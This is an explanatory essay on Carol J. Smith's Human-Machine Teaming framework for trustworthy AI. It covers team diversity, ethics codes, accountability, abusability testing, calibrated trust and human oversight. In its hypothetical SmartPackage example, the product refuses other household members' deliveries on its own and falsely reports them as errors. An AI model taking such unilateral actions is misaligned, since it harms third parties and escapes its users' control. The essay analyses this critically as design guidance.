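# Carol J. Smith's "Designing Trustworthy AI": A Human-Machine Teaming Framework for Development Teams

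## What the paper is and whom it was written for

*Designing Trustworthy AI* (2019) is a short paper by Carol J. Smith, a researcher in human-machine interaction at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It offers guidance to teams that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, particularly for government. It lists qualities a system should have and describes activities that help a team learn what people need from the system and what worries them about it. Smith calls this the Human-Machine Teaming (HMT) Framework. In human-machine teaming, people and machines each do part of a shared task and depend on each other to complete it.

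Smith posted the paper to arXiv, a public repository of research papers, on 8 October 2019. She then presented it at a symposium on AI in government and the public sector, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in Arlington, Virginia, on 7 and 8 November.

### Smith's background

Smith came to AI from user experience (UX) research, the study of how people understand and use a system. Its usual methods are interviews, observation and usability tests, in which a researcher watches where someone gets stuck while doing a set task with the system. She had 18 years of experience in such research and had worked on AI since 2015, according to a speaker's biography from about 2020, RSA Conference's *Carol Smith*. In an earlier job at Goodyear Tire, she worked on mining vehicles with tires 15 feet high and had to understand how the people sitting 30 feet up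 managed these machines and knew what was going on, as she told O'Neill (2020) in the podcast interview *What Can Carol Smith’s Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us*. She also managed UX design at IBM Watson, IBM's AI business, according to Evergreen Podcasts' *Designing Ethical AI with Carol Smith*.

Smith joined Uber's self-driving unit in 2017, believing that driverless cars were close. Prototypes were already driving around her neighborhood, and she hoped her children could use them instead of learning to drive. She had given up that hope by the time she spoke to O'Neill in December 2020. At Uber she studied potential passengers, to learn what they would expect of the car and how the company might gain their trust. She also studied the operators, who had to read the vehicle's information and work out what it needed and where it would move next, and the company's developers, who needed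 a view of their system that was easy to take in but kept the underlying complexity.

Her next employer, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), is a Defense Department research center established in 1984 (Smith, 2021, *Navigating the Complexity of Trust*). Some of its projects begin with a customer's request. Smith's example, in an interview with Rice and Resmini in *There is No AI without IA*, was a public challenge to assess disaster damage from satellite images by computer. Staff can also propose work that interests them, and she said the framework began that way. It was therefore her own idea, and it has no standing as policy. The slides for a later talk, *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences* (Smith, 2022), carry a notice that the views in them should not be read as an official government position.

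The defense setting affects how one should read the word "government". Smith's abstract refers to the public sector and never mentions the military. But when the institute introduced the framework in SEI Podcasts (2020), it described the purpose as trustworthy systems that can "effectively augment warfighters". Smith told O'Neill that many soldiers have no background in computer science, and that her job was partly to explain to them what a system was doing so that they could keep proper control of it. The same short framework has to serve both an office that handles citizens' records and a unit in the field, which may be one reason it is so general.

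### Teaming, trust and trustworthiness

Smith used the phrase "human-machine teaming" for the relationship between Uber's operators and their vehicles. The car drives while the operator watches, and the operator has to know what the car needs and what it will do next. If the operator cannot tell, the arrangement fails even if the software works exactly as its developers intended, so a team that tests only its software has examined only part of the relationship. *Trusted Partners*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also treats teaming as a relationship. It asks researchers to look at the human, the machine and the interactions between them, because each affects the others.

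The word "teaming" can mislead because it suggests colleagues of roughly equal standing, whereas Smith insists in her abstract on keeping "humans safe and in control". The metaphor also calls for caution because people's trust in technology may work differently from their trust in a person, even though they respond to both in some of the same ways. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes this point from earlier reviews of the research.

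The paper's title refers to trustworthiness, but much of its argument concerns trust. A system is trustworthy if it merits reliance for a given use, while trust is a person's willingness to rely on it, whether or not that reliance is merited. CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams* describes trust in terms of an individual's confidence that the technology's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its goals. Such confidence can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with the machine.

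A car's fuel gauge that reads a quarter full when the tank is empty is not trustworthy, but a driver who relies on it to cross a desert still trusts it. Another driver, who once owned a car with a bad gauge, may refuse to believe an accurate one and stop for fuel every fifty miles. Repairing the first gauge would make it trustworthy, but it wouldn't help the second driver, whose gauge already works.

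Smith writes in the abstract that human-machine teams are strongest when users "can trust AI systems to behave as expected, safely, securely, and understandably". "Can trust" could mean that users feel able to rely on the system, for which a friendly voice and a polished screen might be enough, or that they would be right to rely on it. The rest of the sentence favors the second reading because it is about how the system behaves. Smith is clearer in the slides for her 2024 keynote, *Letting Go of the Numbers* (Carnegie Mellon University), where she describes trustworthy systems as ones that developers build for a specific context of use, with appropriate data, and that are robust and secure. Her later work also made calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do, an explicit goal.

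### Why the public sector raises the stakes

In the abstract, Smith singles out government because its applications "affect broad populations". A fault that would annoy a few hundred customers of a small firm can affect everyone who deals with an agency. The abstract leaves out another reason that seems at least as important, which is that people usually can't switch tax offices the way they can often switch companies.

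Smith had described this kind of fault two months before she posted the paper, in *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences* (2019), an essay in the journal of the User Experience Professionals Association. She retells a Reuters report about an AI system that Amazon had built to screen job applicants. The system had learned from its data to prefer men. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. Amazon eventually gave up on the project. Unlike a rejected job applicant, who could at least try another employer, someone whom a public agency wrongly refuses may have nowhere else to apply.

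Smith also doesn't think a new system will fix an old process. She told O'Neill that developers had tried to build AI for mortgage lending, where the historical data have a known bias, and that the bias had passed into the systems. She called the idea that AI would remove it "nonsense". She agreed that a team can start by sorting projects, and that some need little more than good, secure software. But if a system deals with the public in any way, or with an area already known to be risky, she wanted much more work on protecting people and their data.

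Stein, the IBM director who chaired the symposium, likewise wrote afterwards that AI in government faces a higher standard for transparency, fairness and explainability, and for operating without unintended consequences. The symposium was in its fifth year and was the largest so far, and he noted a particularly strong emphasis on AI that users could trust and accept. Major Adam Taliaferro of the US Army's Futures Command told the audience that the commander owns the risk, and so must know how much to trust an AI system and the confidence level of its recommendation. Aleksandra Mojsilovic of IBM presented "Fact Sheets", documents that record how developers built a model and what its limits are. Trust in AI was therefore a familiar topic to Smith's audience, but she had to explain why people from her own discipline belonged on an AI team.

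Smith grouped UX, product design, interaction design and many related disciplines as "curiosity experts" with the symposium's audience in mind, according to Forrester's *How To Fight Bias In Machine-Learning-Based Experiences*, which reports an interview with her about the paper. Someone who has never worked with a designer may not know or care how an interaction designer differs from a UX researcher. From the invented label, an engineer can see that these people are useful for asking questions without having to learn the difference.

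Much of the paper's content also appears in the August essay, which calls for a diverse group, a code of ethics, early thinking about worst cases and a way for humans to turn the system off. But Smith addressed the essay to UX professionals, and urged them to take responsibility for choosing the data, training the system and maintaining it, areas where others were not asking the necessary questions. In the paper she addressed the whole development team, a sensible change because a UX researcher who raises concerns alone is easy to ignore. Smith told Forrester that engineers sometimes call an algorithm a "black box" to dismiss such concerns.

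### The gap in guidance, and what Smith offered to fill it

Smith wrote that people in AI were discussing ethics and trust a great deal, but that there were "few frameworks available for people to use as guidance" when they built something. An organization could declare that its AI would be fair without giving its programmers any better idea of what to do.

"Few" was fair, but some guidance did exist. A year earlier MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, had published *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). It draws on more than two decades of research into how people work with automation, and gives developers a way of organizing that research, a method for engaging with users and a set of requirements to adapt to their own projects. The guide starts from the question of what makes a machine an effective teammate,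 and is written for systems engineers and the people who draw up requirements. Smith starts from ethics and addresses the whole development team. The two works overlap, but a team could reasonably want both.

MITRE (2024) later made the same complaint, observing that principles for AI can be "too abstract to be actionable" and asking what a data science team would do differently if someone told it to make sure its AI was "fair and governable". Many frameworks existed by then. MITRE cites a 2021 comparison by Blasch and colleagues, who found that competing frameworks used different vocabulary for a handful of shared principles. So Smith had identified a real difficulty, and writing more frameworks did not resolve it. Hers may not resolve it either, since "respectful" is not obviously easier to act on than "fair".

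Smith says that the HMT Framework will guide developers "when used with a set of technical ethics", by which she means a written set of values that the team has agreed to share. Those values come from outside the framework, which describes the system that such a team should be trying to build. In the abstract she describes that system as accountable, de-risked, respectful, secure, honest and usable. In talks and interviews she groups these qualities into four themes: accountability to humans, being "cognizant of speculative risks and benefits", respect together with security, and honesty together with usability. "Cognizant" is a better word than "de-risked" because a team can know about a risk without being able to remove it, and "de-risked" suggests that the risk has been removed.

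Smith adds activities that help teams apply these qualities in their daily work. The abstract mentions one, usability testing, which can show whether the intended audience understands how the AI system works. Her training as a UX researcher matters most here. A developer may be convinced that an explanation is clear, but the easiest way to find out is to show it to someone who did not write it. The right explanation also depends on the person. In her conversation with O'Neill, Smith gave the example of the Bloomberg Terminal, a screen of financial data that looks like a mess to most people but that analysts find enormously helpful. Likewise, a technician repairing a system needs different information from someone who only uses it. The institute separately published a companion checklist that turns the themes into points for a team to discuss.

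Smith built the framework from reviews of existing ethical codes and of good practice in human-computer interaction and software development. Her abstract mentions no experiment and no trial of the framework on a real project, so its support is secondhand. Ethical codes record what a profession thinks it ought to do, while good practice in software comes from experience, though mostly with systems simpler than the ones Smith had in mind. She also told O'Neill that the basic rules of design still hold for AI, but that designers who have mostly worked on websites find it a huge change to deal with systems whose data and behavior shift over time.

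How much this matters depends on which of Smith's claims we consider. In the middle of the abstract she writes that the framework "will guide" teams to create systems with all six qualities. A review of codes and practices cannot establish that; it would take a comparison between teams that used the framework and teams that did not. At the end she says only that it will support teams in "identifying potential issues ahead of time" and in making good experiences for people. This smaller claim is much easier to believe, since a team that spends an afternoon asking what could go wrong will usually think of something.

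## Applying the framework, from forming the team to planning for misuse

### Forming the team

Applying the framework starts with choosing who will build the system. In *Creating a Curious, Ethical, and Diverse AI Workforce*, Smith (2020) argued to a national-security audience that people with similar educations and worldviews tend to miss the same problems. An employer that keeps hiring from the same few degree programs gets colleagues who bond easily and know the same things, but they may also share a gap in their knowledge that nobody on the team can notice.

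Smith wants teams with varied skills, including machine learning experts, programmers, "curiosity experts" such as UX researchers, and people who know the setting where the system will operate. She also wants variety in life experience, including disability, social status and the experience of being an outsider. For example, she told O'Neill that couples often share the passwords to their smart thermostats and speakers. If one partner becomes violent and then moves out, that person may still have access, and can change the temperature or volume remotely until life in the home is unbearable. Someone who has left such a partner is much more likely to think of this than a developer who has never felt unsafe.

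This is a good argument because the developer lacks knowledge that goodwill can't supply. Another of Smith's examples is weaker. O'Neill, a former touring musician, asked what his life could contribute to a system for soldiers. Smith answered that he had crammed too much equipment and too many people into a van, much as soldiers do. But a team could learn about cramped vehicles by asking any soldier, whereas few people will tell a researcher they have just met about an abusive partner.

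In the slides for a January 2022 workshop, Smith also cites "Why Diverse Teams Are Smarter", a *Harvard Business Review* article by David Rock and Heidi Grant, for the claims that diverse teams focus more on facts, process them more carefully and are more innovative. Even if they are all true, these claims about teams in general don't show that a diverse team will foresee more of the harm an AI system could do, which is what the framework needs.

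Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is a more relevant case. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft had no plan for that. Smith suggests in *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences* that a team with more people from marginalized groups might have anticipated this, but she says little is known about who was on the team. Her suggestion is therefore a plausible guess about one case, and the smart-home example remains her better argument.

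Smith thinks hiring one or two people who differ from the rest of the team isn't enough, because the majority will tend to dismiss their experience for being different. She points to Atlassian, a software company that in 2016 began reporting how people from underrepresented backgrounds were spread across its teams. A company-wide figure can look good even when everyone on the team with the riskiest product has a similar background. Managers also have to make it safe to speak, since a story about an ex-partner is hard to bring up in a planning meeting. A team of eight can't include every relevant experience, so it will still need to do research with people outside it.

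### Agreeing on a set of ethics

A varied team will disagree about what is acceptable, so Smith recommends a shared set of values, which she calls technology ethics and compares to the code of medical ethics that physicians follow. In the workshop, she said such a code reconciles cultural differences, counterbalances commercial pressure, and gives people explicit permission to question what they are building. The permission may be the most useful of these in practice, because a junior programmer who would hesitate to say that a feature bothers her can point to a principle that her manager has already accepted.

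Smith's example of a code is the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence. Its ten principles are well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity inclusion, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development.

These are as abstract as the principles MITRE complained about, and they can conflict with one another. For example, a camera that photographs a parcel on the doorstep reassures the customer waiting for it but intrudes on a neighbor walking past. The team still has to settle such conflicts, and Smith expects it to turn the shared principles into "clear directives" about what the system will do. Her earlier essay gives one example, that humans will always be responsible for decisions about human life.

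Other codes are available, including one from the Association for Computing Machinery and the guidance that IBM and Microsoft wrote for themselves. A defense team can use the five principles that the Defense Department adopted in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The proposal behind them is closer to engineering than the Montréal list. Under "reliable", for instance, the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* calls for an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and a team can easily check whether it has written one down. But none of the five names suggests democratic participation or sustainable development. The choice of code therefore affects which questions a team is likely to ask, and a city government that borrowed the military list might miss some that matter to its residents.

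Borrowing an existing framework saves a team from drafting its own code. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a paper on how teams can anticipate hazards, cites Smith in describing an existing framework as a common starting point. It adds that the work is difficult for teams but "does not have to be onerous".

### Designing to the four themes

Once the team has settled its values, it can turn to the system, starting with the first of Smith's four themes, accountability to humans. This theme requires that people keep ultimate control and can monitor the risk. Smith is strictest about significant decisions, which are those that affect a person's life, quality of life, health or reputation. The system must explain any significant decision it makes, and a person must be able to override, appeal and reverse it. The team must also state explicitly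 which responsibilities belong to the system and which to people.

Smith says that humans are responsible for final decisions of this kind, but she also sets rules for significant decisions "made by the system". If a person made every such decision, there would be no system decisions to override. Her remark to O'Neill that "ideally" humans would always make the final decision suggests that she sees override and appeal as protections for when this doesn't happen. They work less well when the harm is permanent. A benefits office can restore a payment it wrongly stopped, but nobody can reverse a fatal crash. In cases like the crash, a person has to intervene before the system acts, which helps only if that person can control it in practice.

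Being cognizant of speculative risks and benefits means looking for everything people might do with the system, good and bad, and for unintended consequences. Smith told O'Neill that this has to happen at the very start of a project because some decisions are hard to change later. She compared it to accessibility for disabled users, which developers also like to postpone but can't add effectively at the end.

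Smith contrasted this early work with the trolley problem, in which a trolley will kill somebody whichever track it takes. That puzzle is about a choice in the moment, whereas a design team has months to ask how to prevent that moment, where the trolley should stop and who needs to know that it has stopped. Precautions need the same scrutiny. When Smith considered whether a military vehicle should stop automatically if someone loses control of it, she also asked what new risk the stop would create. One can imagine the vehicle stopping in the middle of an ambush.

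The theme of respect and security covers fairness, accessibility and inclusion, and also requires the system to be robust, valid and reliable. Its most concrete requirement is to limit data collection. In *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022), Smith tells teams to "only collect what is necessary", advice she had given O'Neill two years earlier. This is a good rule partly because nobody can steal data that the agency never collected. Smith also wants security that people can understand. If logging in is too awkward, they will write the password on a sticky note, which makes the system less secure.

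Honesty and usability require a system to identify itself as AI, so that people using a chatbot or smart speaker know they aren't talking to a human. People should also learn who built the system, where its data came from, and what its limits and known biases are. Smith described to O'Neill a presentation about a system that was significantly biased against certain candidates. Its users knew about the bias, so instead of having to trust the system for every candidate or none, they used it where it only made the work faster and avoided it where they expected a biased answer.

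Smith thinks a system without any bias is impossible. She asks developers to reduce harmful bias and to show they are aware of bias that has a purpose. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast is biased toward false alarms, and most people would want it that way.

Smith also tells teams to "overcommunicate" about problems, but honesty and usability can conflict here. O'Neill warned her that too much explanation can overwhelm people, and Smith agreed that even experts need the right information at the right time. A page of caveats that nobody reads is honest only in a formal sense. Usability testing would show whether people have understood the two or three limits that affect what they are about to do.

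### The checklist and the exercises

Teams can use the institute's companion document, the Checklist and Agreement, to discuss these demands in their meetings. Smith told O'Neill that the subjects include how the team controls the system, when control passes from the human to the machine and back, how to present the data, its source and its biases, and how to show people the system's strengths and weaknesses. She wants teams to use the document with their technology ethics to bridge the gap between "do no harm" and reality.

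Smith asks team members to work through the checklist alone and then meet to discuss their concerns, according to Forrester. If the group began together, the most senior engineer could declare an item finished and the others might keep their doubts to themselves. Writing down answers first puts any disagreements on record before the meeting.

A checklist can remind a team to consider harms without helping it identify them. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* notes that Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, for example, includes a step for envisioning harms but gives no explicit method for doing so. Smith provides two exercises for this purpose.

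One is abusability testing, which she credits Dan Brown with popularizing. The team takes a scenario, lists the system's benefits, and then considers what could happen if someone hacked the system, switched it off by accident or used its data to hurt another person. In her workshop, Smith used a template by Anna Abovyan and Allison Cosby, which also has the team consider severe abuse and take the perspective of people in frequently marginalized groups. Taking that perspective helps a team that lacks such people, though it is a poor substitute for asking them. Smith adds prompts for when ideas run out, such as what happens if the electricity fails, there is no phone signal or the system has a back door.

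In the other exercise, the team invents an episode of *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology going wrong, about its own product. Smith takes the idea from Casey Fiesler, who has used it to teach technology ethics. In one version, participants also write plot points and made-up quotes and design a movie poster. A story needs people in it and has to continue after the first thing goes wrong, so an engineer may take a privacy risk more seriously in a story than as a line in a table.

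The team then plans for the problems it has imagined. Smith wants it to decide who can report misuse and to whom, who can turn the system off, whom they must notify and what the consequences will be. In her earlier essay, she also asks who loses access or service when the system goes down, and says that if a system misbehaves and its developers don't know why, "it is time to shut it down". That would have been easy for Tay, but shutting down a system that pays people's rent would itself cause harm, so the plan needs some other way to keep the payments going.

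### A worked example: SmartPackage

Smith's workshop applied these ideas to an imaginary product called SmartPackage. It tracks a consumer's online orders, sends an alert with a picture when a parcel arrives, and manages returns. Its developers then add a feature that reports delivery problems. In Smith's *Black Mirror* episode, the trouble starts in homes where several people receive parcels. The developers designed SmartPackage for individual use, so it begins to refuse deliveries for other members of the household and reports them to the shipping companies as errors.

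A team could answer most of Smith's questions about the product well and still release it with this fault. On accountability, she gives the consumer control over notifications and the camera, and asks whether the system or the consumer adds new purchases and vendors and decides when to send an alert. None of that concerns who may refuse a parcel. On respect and security, she asks who can see the shipments, the pictures and the address, and how the product protects personal information.

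In her abusability test of the reporting feature, Smith asks about the "limits to functionality", a question that would have revealed this problem. SmartPackage has a record of what its user ordered but not of who else lives there, so it can't distinguish a roommate's parcel from one delivered to the wrong door. Asking how someone might abuse the feature would have helped less, since nobody in the story is abusing anything.

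Smith's slides describe the fault but don't propose a repair, so what follows is an addition to her example. The obvious repair, having the user register everyone in the household, would fail whenever a guest ordered something. It would also collect the names and purchases of people who never chose the product. And it could show a controlling partner everything the other partner buys, which is close to the danger in Smith's smart-home example.

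It would be better if SmartPackage could not refuse parcels on its own. It would leave an unfamiliar parcel where it is and ask its user about it, and it would return the parcel or report an error only if the user told it to. This needs no new data. A user could still abuse the system by refusing a roommate's parcel out of spite, so the shipping company could hold any refused parcel for a few days to let the person named on the label claim it. This would make the refusal appealable and reversible.

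The team should treat every refusal of a parcel as a significant decision, because SmartPackage can't detect from the outside of the box what it contains. Refusing shoes matters little, but refusing medicine affects somebody's health. To be honest with users, the team must also state plainly during setup that the product recognizes only orders linked to their account.

A "report a problem" button inside the app wouldn't help the roommate, who has no account. O'Neill made the general point to Smith that these systems affect third parties who are not users. A phone number on the delivery notice would give them a way to report problems. The team should also name a person who can switch off refusals for every customer while tracking keeps working, and who will tell customers and the shipping companies when this happens. Otherwise the companies might go on acting on false error reports after the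 fault is gone.

### The complaint that this slows projects

This kind of design work takes time, and O'Neill told Smith that it can feel like a tax on a project. Smith agreed that it can feel slow to teams using Agile, a way of building software in short cycles. But she thinks it is "a win" if a release takes three weeks instead of two because the team thought more carefully and protected people.

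The numbers are only an illustration, but three weeks instead of two is 50% longer, which many managers would not call "slightly slower". Smith also said that she mostly works on prototypes and doesn't face this pressure herself. Her point about early decisions answers the complaint better. Removing SmartPackage's ability to refuse parcels takes almost no work while the feature is a sketch, but a good deal more once shipping companies have connected their own systems to it. The team makes up the extra week if it finds a fault like that one, but it may not find any.

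Some early work can also skip most of this. A click-through mock-up that a company uses only to gauge interest is probably not much of a problem, she told O'Neill. She didn't expect many businesses to be persuaded, and thought it would probably take lawsuits for them to understand why the work matters.

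## Helping users trust a system the right amount

Smith advises teams to be honest about their system's limits. This honesty will sometimes make people trust the system less, which is fine if they trusted it too much before. In a November 2021 talk, Smith put the question "Is 100% Trust the Goal?" on a slide, then showed a video of a Tesla on Autopilot in heavy Los Angeles traffic. A driver who trusted that car completely would stop watching the road.

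### Calibrated trust, overtrust and distrust

Smith, citing a handbook chapter by Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee, says users should have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. People who trust a system more than its capabilities justify (overtrust) may misuse it, and people who trust it less (distrust) may stop using it. CSET warns that in military settings either can end in accidents, friendly fire or harm to civilians.

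Smith discussed a more ordinary case in UX Podcast's *Building trust in AI*, a 2023 interview. Per Axbom, one of the hosts, told her he didn't dare use cruise control in heavy snow, because it might detect an obstacle and brake. Smith replied that some people do the opposite. They feel unsafe driving in snow, so they let a semi-autonomous car do it, wrongly thinking it drives better than they do. An advertisement that raised everyone's confidence in these cars might persuade Axbom to use a feature that works, but it would put drivers who already trust the cars too much in more danger.

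### How Smith's wording changed

The 2019 abstract refers to users who can trust a system to behave as expected, but it doesn't use the term "calibrated trust". Smith described most of that idea in December 2020, when she told O'Neill that developers should disclose a system's weaknesses so that people can "determine how best to use the system".

In her 2020 slides, Smith summarized part of the honesty theme as valuing transparency "with the goal of engendering trust". She still used those words in January 2022, two months after the talk in which she had warned about overtrust. In a talk later that year, she changed the goal to "engendering calibrated trust" and added that developers should be open about the system's boundaries and about unfamiliar scenarios.

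People reuse old slides, so these dates show when she changed a phrase, not when she first had the idea. One later slide credits a June 2021 white paper from her institute, to which she contributed, for the claim that people will gain calibrated levels of trust if a system is transparent about its limitations. Still, the added word makes a practical difference, because a team that wants calibrated trust sometimes has to discourage people from using its system, which a team that only wants to engender trust has no reason to do.

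### An example with numbers

Suppose a guard at a gate has to decide whether each approaching vehicle is on an approved list, and an AI system with a camera advises her. The AI is right in 90 of 100 cases by day but only 60 of 100 at night. Working alone, the guard is right in 80 of 100, day or night. Over 100 daytime and 100 night cases, how many errors she makes depends on when she follows the advice.

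| What the guard does | Errors by day | Errors at night | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Never follows the AI | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Follows the AI only by day | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The guard who trusts the AI most makes the most errors. But distrusting it entirely costs her ten errors that she could have avoided.

She needs to know that the AI does badly in the dark. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't help her much. The AI is right in 75% of all cases and she is right in 80%, so if she knew only those two numbers, she would sensibly switch it off.

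The averages also depend on the mix of day and night cases. With 160 cases by day and 40 at night, always following the AI produces 32 errors and never following it produces 40. The ranking of those two policies reverses once more than two thirds of the cases occur by day. Following the AI only by day produces 24 errors and is still the best of the three policies.

The example assumes the guard can tell which condition she is in, which is easy at midnight and harder at dusk or in fog. It also counts every error equally. If letting in the wrong truck is much worse than delaying the right one, she needs to know which kind of error the AI tends to make.

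### What the designer does

A designer can start by telling the guard about the night problem. Where and when the guard learns of it matters, because she won't be thinking of a sentence on page 40 of a manual when headlights appear. Smith makes the general point in her 2021 slides, where she writes that "Transparency isn't clarity."

James Royal-Lawson, the other host of UX Podcast, said that his car beeps at various moments and that he takes the beeps as warnings without knowing what they are about. Smith pointed out that a driver playing loud music may not hear the beep, and that the cars she had seen signaled low wiper fluid about as prominently as urgent problems. If a signal requires an immediate response, the driver has to understand it the first time.

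The guard also needs evidence about individual cases. An image in Smith's 2024 keynote slides from Carnegie Mellon University shows a system reporting a confidence of 0.2203 for one car and 0.9637 for another. Someone who sees both numbers can decide where to look again or use another sensor. But the numbers have to be accurate, which four decimal places don't guarantee. When the system reports a confidence of about 96%, it should be right about 96% of the time. Smith said in the podcast interview that some users need to know when a system's confidence is low, while others may want to see only the results with very high confidence.

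Smith considered the chatbots of 2023 a bad case because they mostly gave people no way to judge how much to trust them. They presented invented and real facts in the same fluent, grammatical sentences, and when they gave references, they didn't necessarily give them for each paragraph or sentence. Good writing is usually some evidence that a human author knows the subject, so readers who trusted fluent answers were applying a rule that had worked for them before.

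The team then has to test the system where people will use it. The gate system's developers might honestly report 90% accuracy after training and testing it only on daytime photographs. Smith's keynote gives other reasons a system may perform differently in use than in the laboratory, including a degraded sensor, a change in how data reach the system, and rare cases missing from the training data. CSET's *Building Trust in AI* calls for careful tests with the right people before a system is widely used. For the gate, this means testing it at night with real guards, preferably including some near the end of a shift, since Smith also lists fatigue among the things that affect human judgment.

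Even a good test gives a result for only one moment, and trust can change afterwards. Smith distinguishes changes that follow an event from changes that come with time, as people gather evidence or go without it. A single dramatic mistake, such as turning away an ambulance, could quickly end the guard's trust. Smith thinks trust is then extremely difficult to rebuild, especially when the stakes are high, and a person who has lost it may put colleagues off the system too. A long period with no evidence can also weaken trust.

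The system also changes over time, so the guard's level of trust can become wrong even if she does nothing differently. If an update raised the system's night accuracy to 90%, her sensible caution would become distrust. If dirt on the lens lowered its daytime accuracy to 60%, her calibrated trust would become overtrust. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring the system's performance, and the designer has to tell her about changes.

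Smith hasn't always applied calibration consistently. In the podcast interview, she disagreed with some studies in which people trusted a system less after it showed them more information. She questioned what those systems were showing and thought that explanations suited to their audience "should build trust". But a clear explanation of the gate system ought to reduce the guard's trust in it at night. Lower trust is a problem only if people then reject advice they should have taken, and finding out whether they do requires looking at their decisions.

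### Whether a person's final say is real

Telling the guard about the night problem may not be enough to make her act on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and Smith connects it with overtrust in her later slides. Suppose the guard knows she should ignore the AI at night but is tired and follows it in half of the night cases anyway. If those cases are no easier than the rest, she makes 20 errors where she follows it and 10 where she doesn't. With her 10 daytime errors, she makes 40 in total, as many as if she had never used the AI.

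This complicates Smith's theme of accountability to humans, which relies on people to make the final decision when it is significant. An official who reviews hundreds of recommendations, most of them correct, has little time for each and may have to explain herself whenever she disagrees. She can end up approving everything, and then the outcomes are the same as they would have been without her, even though a human officially decided each case.

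Ben Green makes this objection about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to escape blame.

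Smith's best reply would be that she asks for more than a signature. She wants people to be able to appeal and reverse significant decisions, and someone who has wrongly lost a benefit has a strong reason to find the mistake that a busy official missed. In the podcast interview, she also called for subject experts, people who monitor the system and regular audits. She accepted that a second AI system might help with monitoring but didn't want it to do the job alone, because both systems "could be completely wrong". An AI and a person who habitually agrees with it could also both be wrong, so her argument supports independent checks more than human ones.

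A team can test whether the guard's check is independent by including vehicles on which the AI is known to be wrong and counting how many of those errors she catches. If she catches few, the system could withhold its advice at night until she has entered her own decision. This would take longer but would stop the advice from influencing her first judgment. Green proposes a similar approach for institutions, in which an agency would have to show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

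One reason to give the person the final say is that people make better decisions in some respects. Smith's slides from 2022 and 2024 list judgment, recognizing bias and responding to change among the activities at which humans are "(still) better". The "still" is apt, because this advantage may not last. If the gate system became right in 95 of 100 cases at any hour, a guard who overrode it on her own judgment would usually make things worse.

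The other reason is responsibility. Smith told O'Neill that a soldier must remain responsible for decisions about life, because an AI system has no rights or responsibilities and is "just a computer". This reason would still hold however accurate AI became. But it depends on the soldier having had a real chance to decide, and it seems unfair to hold her responsible for a recommendation she had four seconds to check.

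### Trust and control among the public

The guard can override the AI, but the drivers at her gate can't. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied how people in the drivers' position react. They registered their design and hypotheses in advance, then ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom. Participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or risk assessment in bail decisions. In some versions humans ran the service, and in others AI was involved. Some of the AI versions emphasized that the decisions were hard to understand, that the government would find it hard to go back to working without the AI, or that citizens had no clear way to challenge the result.

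When the description emphasized efficiency, AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When it emphasized one of the problems, both dropped sharply in all three policy areas. An agency that measured only trust after launching an efficient new service would therefore get encouraging results and miss the loss of control. Wuttke and colleagues call this danger "failure by success" because early gains can hide problems that people notice later.

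The three problems correspond closely to Smith's demands that significant decisions be explained, open to override and open to appeal, so the experiment gives some reason to think she chose things the public cares about. It doesn't show that her remedies work, because telling people that a service offers no appeal is different from adding an appeal and seeing whether they feel more in control. The participants were also reacting to a few sentences about a service, and someone who has been refused a benefit might react quite differently. Finally, a well-designed appeals page could make people feel more in control without giving them a better chance of overturning a decision.

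### Measuring trustworthiness and trust

By 2023 Smith was leading the Trust Lab at her institute. That October she discussed how to measure an AI system's trustworthiness with the design researchers Katherine-Marie Robinson and Alex Steiner on SEI Podcasts. According to the podcast's episode summary, building appropriate trust requires managing expectations of what AI can realistically deliver.

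In her 2024 keynote, Smith calls accuracy, robustness, speed and similar numbers necessary but "not adequate". Her example is an overnight flight from the United States to Rome that landed more than 20 minutes early and used less fuel. The flight was a success by those numbers, but the passengers had a late meal, less time to sleep and an uncomfortable night.

Smith proposes to measure fairness, the likelihood of failure, explainability, usability and usage. She includes explainability because a system can be right for the wrong reasons. In one example, an image classifier correctly labels some pictures of a balance beam but also labels a horizontal bar as one, presumably because it has learned to recognize something else that gymnastics photographs have in common. In her high-stakes example, a system infers that Carol organized a protest from data showing that she was in town at the time.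 An accuracy score based on easy cases would not reveal either fault.

Usage is a riskier measure, since people may use a system heavily because it helps them, because they overtrust it or because a manager told them to. In the gate example, the guard who follows the AI in all 200 cases has the highest usage and the most errors. A team would learn more by recording usage separately for day and night and comparing each figure with the AI's accuracy at that time.

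The five measures would also be incomplete if a team applied them only to the system, because calibrated trust is a match between the system and a person's reliance on it. To work on this harder measurement, the Defense Department started the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023, with Smith's institute as a partner. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes how an Army laboratory working for the center gathered measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers, in settings that ranged from tabletop exercises and simulations to mock combat. The range of settings is valuable because soldiers may say in a tabletop exercise that they would check a recommendation and then not check it under pressure.

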